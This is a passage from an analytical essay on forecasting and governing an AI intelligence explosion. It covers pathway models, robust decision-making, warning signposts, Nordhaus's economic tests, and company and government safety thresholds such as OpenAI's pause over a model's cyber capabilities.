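Critics object that long chains of steps push estimates down, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him about an even chance at each, and arrived at 2 per cent, but Trump won. The hurdles were not independent, since a candidate who clears the first three is probably stronger than expected and more likely to clear the rest. People also hesitate to give any step a very high probability. Someone who never gives a step more than 80 per cent can give a chain of three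 steps at most about 51 per cent, and a chain of six about 26 per cent, even if each step is nearly certain.

A chain can also leave out other routes to the same outcome, as Rutherford's calculation left out Szilard's neutrons. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of an explosion by some route that neither assessor has listed, such as a new way of making chips, and that it is independent of the first. A's total rises from 24 to about 28 per cent, and B's from 1 to about 6 per cent. A low estimate is therefore much more sensitive to omissions than a high one, so anyone who uses a chain to dismiss a singularity needs to look hard for other routes.

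Defenders of pathway models can reply that a fault tree has room for other routes, including one labelled "something else". They can keep the steps few, and ask for each probability only after imagining that the earlier steps have happened. They can also build a second chain for the opposite outcome. If A gives 24 per cent to an explosion and only 50 per cent to there being none, the two don't add up to 100 per cent, so at least one chain is wrong. Vague stories, meanwhile, push estimates up. In experiments by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people often judged a detailed story more probable than a plainer one that included it, which is impossible. A chain makes anyone proposing a vivid scenario count the conditions it requires.

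The other common objection is that the numbers look more precise than they are. If A is unsure of each step and gives ranges of 0.7 to 0.9, 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.8, the total could be anywhere from 8 to 50 per cent. A single figure of "24 per cent" leaves out that range, but verbal estimates are even less precise. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, and the answers ran from 20 to 80 per cent, although they had all signed the same sentence. So it is better to give numbers with their ranges, and to use a pathway model mainly for finding the step where people disagree, since the total is the least trustworthy number in the table.

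### Policies that hold up under several models

A and B may never agree on that total, and a government may have to act anyway. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed robust decision-making for such cases, which they call deep uncertainty. It exists when people don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how likely the outcomes are or how to value them. Instead of settling those questions first, the analysts start from the possible policies:

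1. They list the policies and the background models that people actually hold.
2. They work out how each policy would do under each model, often in thousands of computer runs with different assumptions.
3. They measure each policy's *regret* under each model, meaning how much worse it does than the best policy for that model.
4. They look for conditions in which the most promising policy fails, change the policy, and run the comparison again.

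In another invented example, with losses in arbitrary units, a government can wait, ban the use of AI for AI research, or license it. Under the licence, companies must admit inspectors and show that they can stop a research run.

| Policy | Loss if bottlenecks hold | Loss if growth is fast but steady | Loss if there is an explosion | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 30 | 1,000 | 800 |
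| Ban | 100 | 90 | 200 | 100 |
| License | 5 | 15 | 260 | 60 |

Waiting is best if bottlenecks hold, and a ban is best if there is an explosion. The licence is never far from the best option, so it has the lowest maximum regret. Both assessors would also choose the licence if each divided the remaining probability equally between the other two models, even though their probabilities of an explosion differ by a factor of 24. A would expect a loss of 70 from the licence, 120 from the ban and 251 from waiting, while B would expect losses of about 12, 96 and 25.

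The analyst tests each policy against each of the three models separately, so one policy can do well under all of them although they contradict each other, as a coat can suit both rain and snow. Grunwald would doubt that this can work for a singularity. He thinks robust strategies need a corridor of plausible futures because nothing sensible follows from contradictory premises, but the analyst doesn't combine the models into one argument. Grunwald is right that it matters which futures are allowed. If anyone may add any future, somebody will add one in which inspectors steal the software and cause the explosion themselves, and the licence will then look terrible. People still have to agree on which models to include, although that is easier than agreeing on their probabilities.

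The method has mostly helped water managers. In 2012 the US Bureau of Reclamation used it in a study of the Colorado River, for which it had decades of measurements and a detailed simulation. No comparable measurements or simulation exist for self-improving AI. An analyst could run the economic models with values of r from 0.5 to 2 and with many weights for labour and chips, but the equations themselves might be wrong.

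The fourth step is therefore the most useful for a singularity, because it shows which practical assumptions a policy depends on. The licence does well in the table only because inspectors can usually stop a dangerous run. If they couldn't, and the licence's loss in an explosion were 800 instead of 260, A would expect to lose about 200 under the licence and would switch to the ban, while B would still prefer the licence. A government can test this year whether a company can stop a research run on demand, whatever its advisers believe about the singularity.

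## Can warning signs replace prediction?

A government that can stop a dangerous research run still has to know when to do it. If nobody can forecast the date of a singularity, officials could watch for its first signs and act when they appear. This would require less foresight than forecasting the date, but officials would still have to choose the right signs and leave enough time to respond.

### Signposts and thresholds

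In 2010 a committee of the National Research Council designed a warning system for American defence and intelligence officials, who worried about being surprised by new technologies. The committee thought such a system should give decision-makers more time, even if it could not predict the future accurately. Most forecasts start to go out of date once they are finished, so this one would run continuously. In outline:

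1. Forecasters write stories about futures that would matter a great deal, however unlikely they seem.
2. For each story, they work backwards to the discoveries, prices or laws that would have to come first. These are the *signposts*.
3. They set a threshold for each signpost.
4. Computers and people watch for measurements that cross a threshold.
5. Any expert can send a signal for further study, even if no other expert agrees.
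6. Insiders and outsiders review the system separately, at least once a year. After a surprise, they test whether other methods would have caught it sooner.

The fifth step reduces the chance of missing a real warning. Suppose 20 experts independently assess one, and each has a 20 per cent chance of recognising it. A majority would almost never do so, but the chance that at least one does is about 99 per cent. The step also increases false alarms. If each expert wrongly flags a harmless signal 5 per cent of the time, at least one of the 20 will flag it 64 per cent of the time. That rate is tolerable if a flag leads only to more study, but not if it leads to a laboratory being shut down.

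The committee added the stories in the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies—Report 2* (2010). It pointed out that the novelist Tom Clancy and some intelligence analysts had imagined airliners as weapons years before September 2001. But no system was looking for signs that the story might come true, such as flight students who wanted to learn to take off but not to land.

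The atomic bomb shows that signposts can work well when people choose the right ones. H. G. Wells published a story about atomic bombs in 1914, but the signpost was the discovery of an element that could sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Szilard had reasoned that such an element would have to release more neutrons than it absorbed, and physicists found that uranium did so more than six years before the first bomb test. An official tracking the efficiency of particle accelerators instead would have missed this warning.

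The design has little track record. The committee was supposed to evaluate the output of a pilot system called Signtific, but found it "of no use" for forecasting disruptive technologies. The pilot had produced too few signals and signposts, and it hadn't recorded which region or culture they came from. The committee still believed a working version was possible with existing methods.

### Nordhaus's tests

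The best-known warning signs of a singularity come from economics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017, final version 2021), Nordhaus asked what national statistics would look like if computers were about to set off explosive growth.

His argument depends on how easily firms can replace workers with machines, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*. If machines become half as expensive relative to workers and the elasticity is 2, firms use four times as many machines per worker, and their spending on machines doubles relative to wages. If the elasticity is 0.5, they use only about 1.4 times as many, and relative spending on machines falls by 30 per cent. Cheaper computers therefore take over the economy only if the elasticity is above 1. If it is below 1, their share of the economy shrinks, as food's did.

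Let K again be the stock of machines, A their productivity and s the share of output that people invest, but let A grow at a fixed rate h. When the elasticity is above 1, labour eventually hardly matters and output Y is close to cAK, where c is a constant. Then

$$\text{growth rate of } Y \approx h + s\,c\,A_0\,e^{ht}$$

The growth rate grows exponentially, as in Kurzweil's law, so output never becomes infinite at a definite date. Nordhaus chose growth of 20 per cent a year as the threshold for a singularity. In his simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and machine productivity rising 10 per cent a year, growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. Wages also soar, even though workers receive a tiny share of output.

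He then ran six tests on American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

| What he looked for | Why it would appear | What he found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Machines can replace workers | Too close to 1 to tell | Ambiguous |
| Faster productivity growth | Output rises faster than inputs | A peak in the 1950s, and about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
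| A rising share of income going to capital | Machines do more of the work | A rise of almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | Machines build more machines | A slow fall since 1960 | Negative |
| A rising share of computers, software and similar assets in all capital | Firms invest in what improves fastest | A rise, though computers themselves had slipped | Positive |
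| Fast productivity growth outside the computer industry | Gains that statisticians miss in computing should show up among its customers | No broad rise | Negative |

Two of the six tests were positive. A separate test used data on 89 kinds of consumer spending since 1929 to check whether people spend a growing share of their money on goods whose prices fall quickly. They spend a slightly smaller share, which slows growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

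Nordhaus extended the trends for the two positive tests and concluded that a singularity was at least a century away. The first extension actually gives 2100, about 85 years after his data end, but his summary table rounds this to 100 years. In April 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* still cited the century figure as his result.

The estimate of a century offers limited reassurance because it extends a straight line, which is a poor way to project an accelerating process. In Nordhaus's simulated economy, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share rises in proportion to the fifth root of effective capital per worker (AK divided by the number of workers). Capital's share was about 40 per cent, and he expected explosive growth to become obvious at 80. Going from 40 to 80 per cent would multiply the ratio by six, which requires 6⁵, or 7,776, times as much effective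 capital per worker. This takes about 94 years if effective capital per worker grows by 10 per cent a year, but only 27 if it grows by 40 per cent. Nordhaus's data could rule out a singularity already under way in 2015, but they are little help in predicting when one might start.

A singularity could also begin without passing his first test. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines improve by learning from the data it generates, and more machines generate more data. Either process alone produces only finite growth, but together they make output infinite in finite time. In the model, this doesn't require an elasticity above 1 at the start. The economy's tasks can be poor substitutes for one another while machines become able to replace people within each task. An assessor who waited for the economy-wide elasticity to rise might get the signal very late.

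### Newer versions of the tests

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, the most direct successor to Nordhaus's work, scores 12 indicators every month. It kept three of his tests and dropped three others, two of them because they were too hard to measure regularly. The third, whether capital is growing faster than output, could give the wrong result, because machines that become more productive produce more output per unit of capital. Nordhaus's own equation has the same implication, so his negative result on that test may not have been evidence against a singularity.

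In the update of 1 July 2026, two indicators showed strong evidence of a transformation, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab saw "no decisive evidence". The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and research. The neutral indicators included output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and the share of electronics spending that goes to the owners of capital across the whole supply chain. That last share would approach 100 per cent if machines were making machines without human labour.

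Six positive indicators are weaker evidence than they look because of how the lab scores them. The lab uses data up to 2019 to simulate how each indicator might have moved if its trend had gone flat in 2010. A reading in the top 5 per cent of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one in the next 15 per cent as mild. By chance alone, two or three of the 12 indicators would be mild or strong. The method also deliberately counts an old upward trend as evidence if it continues, and both strong indicators are upward trends that began well before modern AI, so AI can't have started them.

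Judgement also affects the scores. An earlier edition from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, called the Takeoff Tracker, described real interest rates as "elevated but not decisively outside" their historical range and rated them neutral. The July edition uses the same description but rates them mild.

Even a basic figure such as last year's productivity growth can be disputed. Fortune (2026) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated American productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7 per cent, nearly double the average of the past decade. He read this as a sign that investment in AI was starting to pay off, though he wanted several more periods of growth before calling it a trend. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* put growth in the same year at about 1.9 per cent, slightly below the long-run average.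 Even the higher figure would not show that AI caused the growth. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* points out that output per hour also rises when firms cut spare hours after a downturn.

Other researchers have tried to detect acceleration directly. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes tracking

$$p = \frac{d\log(\text{rate of improvement})}{d\log(\text{capability})}$$

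over a moving window of recent data. This p is the exponent φ in the economists' equation for the growth of knowledge. If doubling an AI system's capability doubles the speed at which it improves, p is 1. If the speed quadruples, p is 2, and growth is on course for infinity. The paper would accept a claim of a singularity only if p stayed above 1 while no physical limit, such as memory or electrical power, was holding progress back.

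The test is clear, but its result depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose a system's time horizon doubles every three months. Then p is 1 if the horizon is measured in hours, but 0 if it is measured in doublings, because it grows by a constant four doublings a year. The assessor has to justify the choice of unit for the result to be meaningful.

Some measures can't give a warning. In *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019) calculated an 83 per cent probability that AI will surpass human intelligence. They listed nine abilities, such as creativity and learning, and seven milestones, most of them victories at games. They gave each milestone a subjective probability for each ability and combined the numbers with Bayes' theorem. Every ability started at 50 per cent, and no milestone scored below that, so new milestones could raise the total but never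 lower it. They gave no date and no probability at which anyone should act.

### Who was watching in 2026

The companies that build the most capable AI systems have their own thresholds for automated AI research. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set one at two years' worth of progress in a single year. Anthropic estimated that effective computing power, which counts gains from both more chips and better software, had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so the threshold was roughly a thousandfold increase in one year. A projected increase of that size was enough to meet the threshold, so the company could act before the increase happened.

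OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had two levels. A model would reach "High" if it helped every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. It would reach "Critical" if it could do a research scientist's work at a superhuman level, or if, for several months, new generations of models arrived about every four weeks, five times as fast as in 2024. OpenAI called the criterion based on speed a lagging indicator. If "several months" means three, the company would have built about three new generations before meeting that criterion.

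Governments have also set up independent assessments. Yoshua Bengio chaired the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts and advisers nominated by over 30 countries. The report said that by 2030 progress could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate, or accelerate sharply if AI began to speed up AI research. Its organisers had also published two shorter updates in late 2025 because a yearly report was too slow to keep up with the field.

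In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The panel produces a yearly summary of the evidence but is not allowed to recommend policies. Its mandate also excludes military AI, so it could miss an important part of any race between states.

In September 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, one of the offices that assess technology for legislatures, published a short briefing on AI agents. It described agents and the problems they might cause, and reported that the best agent in one study could complete about 30 per cent of software tasks by itself. The briefing assessed an application of technology, as Congress intended in the 1972 Act, but didn't examine what happens if agents take over AI research.

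| Instrument | Who measures | What triggers action | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford tracker | University economists | Nothing | Largely, since it relies on economic statistics |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds | The company | The company's own decision that a model has crossed one | Partly, when it publishes results or admits testers |
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts | Nothing | Yes for published research, no for company secrets |
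| UN panel | 40 appointed experts | Nothing | The same |
| Government Accountability Office | Its staff | Nothing, though Congress can act on its findings | Yes, its reports are public |

The companies have the best measurements and can act on them, but they also have the most to lose from a warning. The independent bodies have less reason to hide one, but they mostly see what companies choose to publish, and no one is required to respond to any result.

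Law and voluntary promises have begun to narrow this gap. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. In September, according to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could check a company's measurements as it makes them, but because the arrangement is voluntary, the company can end it.

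### Whether the warning comes in time

A warning helps only if

$$\text{time left after the sign} > \text{time to measure} + \text{time to decide} + \text{time to act}$$

In the model of AI software with r = 2, about 20 months remain if an alarm sounds after two doublings, and 14 if it sounds after three. A government that needs 18 months to respond would do so in time in the first case but not the second. Eighteen months is realistic for a law. New York's bill on frontier AI, for example, passed the legislature in June 2025 and takes effect in January 2027.

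The government can gain more time by preparing its response than by improving its measurements. In this model, an alarm after ten doublings would be early enough if the government already had the legal power, the inspectors and a tested way to stop a research run, and could act within a month. Without those preparations, the alarm would have to come after only two doublings, when the evidence would be much weaker.

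Nordhaus's indicators do badly on this test. National statistics take months to compile, establishing a trend takes several years of data, and the figures show an effect only after firms have changed how they work. The indicators would be useful for a slow transformation driven by adoption. If the explosion began inside one company, as Cotra fears, most of it could be over before capital's share of income had visibly changed.

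Warning signs can't entirely replace a forecast, because people who start from different estimates will draw different conclusions from the same sign. Suppose a sign is nine times as likely to appear when an intelligence explosion is beginning as when it isn't. Someone who had put the chance of an explosion at 24 per cent should then raise it to about 74 per cent, but someone who had put it at 1 per cent should raise it to only 8 per cent and could reasonably want to wait. They would do better to agree on a response before the sign appears, while neither knows whether it ever will.

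### Measures that run out

A measure can also stop working just when people need it. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable, because only five of its 228 tasks take a person that long. At the pace of growth since 2024, time horizons rise from 12 to 16 hours in about 37 days. METR's next major result, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, was only a lower bound of "at least 16 hours".

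Five tasks are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If a system completes four of them, its true success rate on tasks of that length could be anywhere from 28 to over 99 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. METR can write longer tasks, but a skilled person has to do each one to establish how long it takes. Timing a one-month task takes a month of that person's work, and a useful test needs dozens of such tasks.

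Assessors can reduce the problem by building the next test before systems reach the maximum score on the current one, and by following several measures at once. They could also track quantities that have no maximum, such as the time between comparable improvements in a company's models, but companies would have to disclose that information.

### Thresholds that move, and one that held

Companies can change a threshold, or what they promise to do when a model crosses it. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. Version 3.0 of its policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor and Transformer reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. One argument for this change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But an intelligence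 explosion is most likely to begin during a close race, when the new policy no longer requires a pause.

OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar exception, which allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules. The National Research Council wanted regular reviews, so revision is not in itself a fault, but the council's design also included a permanent record of changes that nobody could alter. A company that had to explain each change to an outside body before making it would find it harder to raise a threshold just to keep a model below it.

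Thresholds have sometimes changed what companies do. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter security to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra is a stronger case. On 7 August 2026, according to Reuters, the company said it could not rule out that Astra would reach the Critical level for cyber attacks, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached that level. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities, and the version OpenAI released to the public refuses advanced cyber requests.

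OpenAI thus gave up some sales and some speed because of a threshold it had set in advance. Its other pauses that year are weaker evidence for thresholds, since several followed security incidents, which are also warnings but come only after something has gone wrong.

The Astra case may be a poor guide to how a company would treat a threshold for AI research. OpenAI could withhold the most dangerous cyber features from customers and still sell the rest of the model. If the dangerous ability is AI research, restricting customers achieves little, because the risk comes from the company's own use of the model. The company would have to slow its own researchers, in private, when the model was most valuable to them and without knowing whether its rivals were doing the same.
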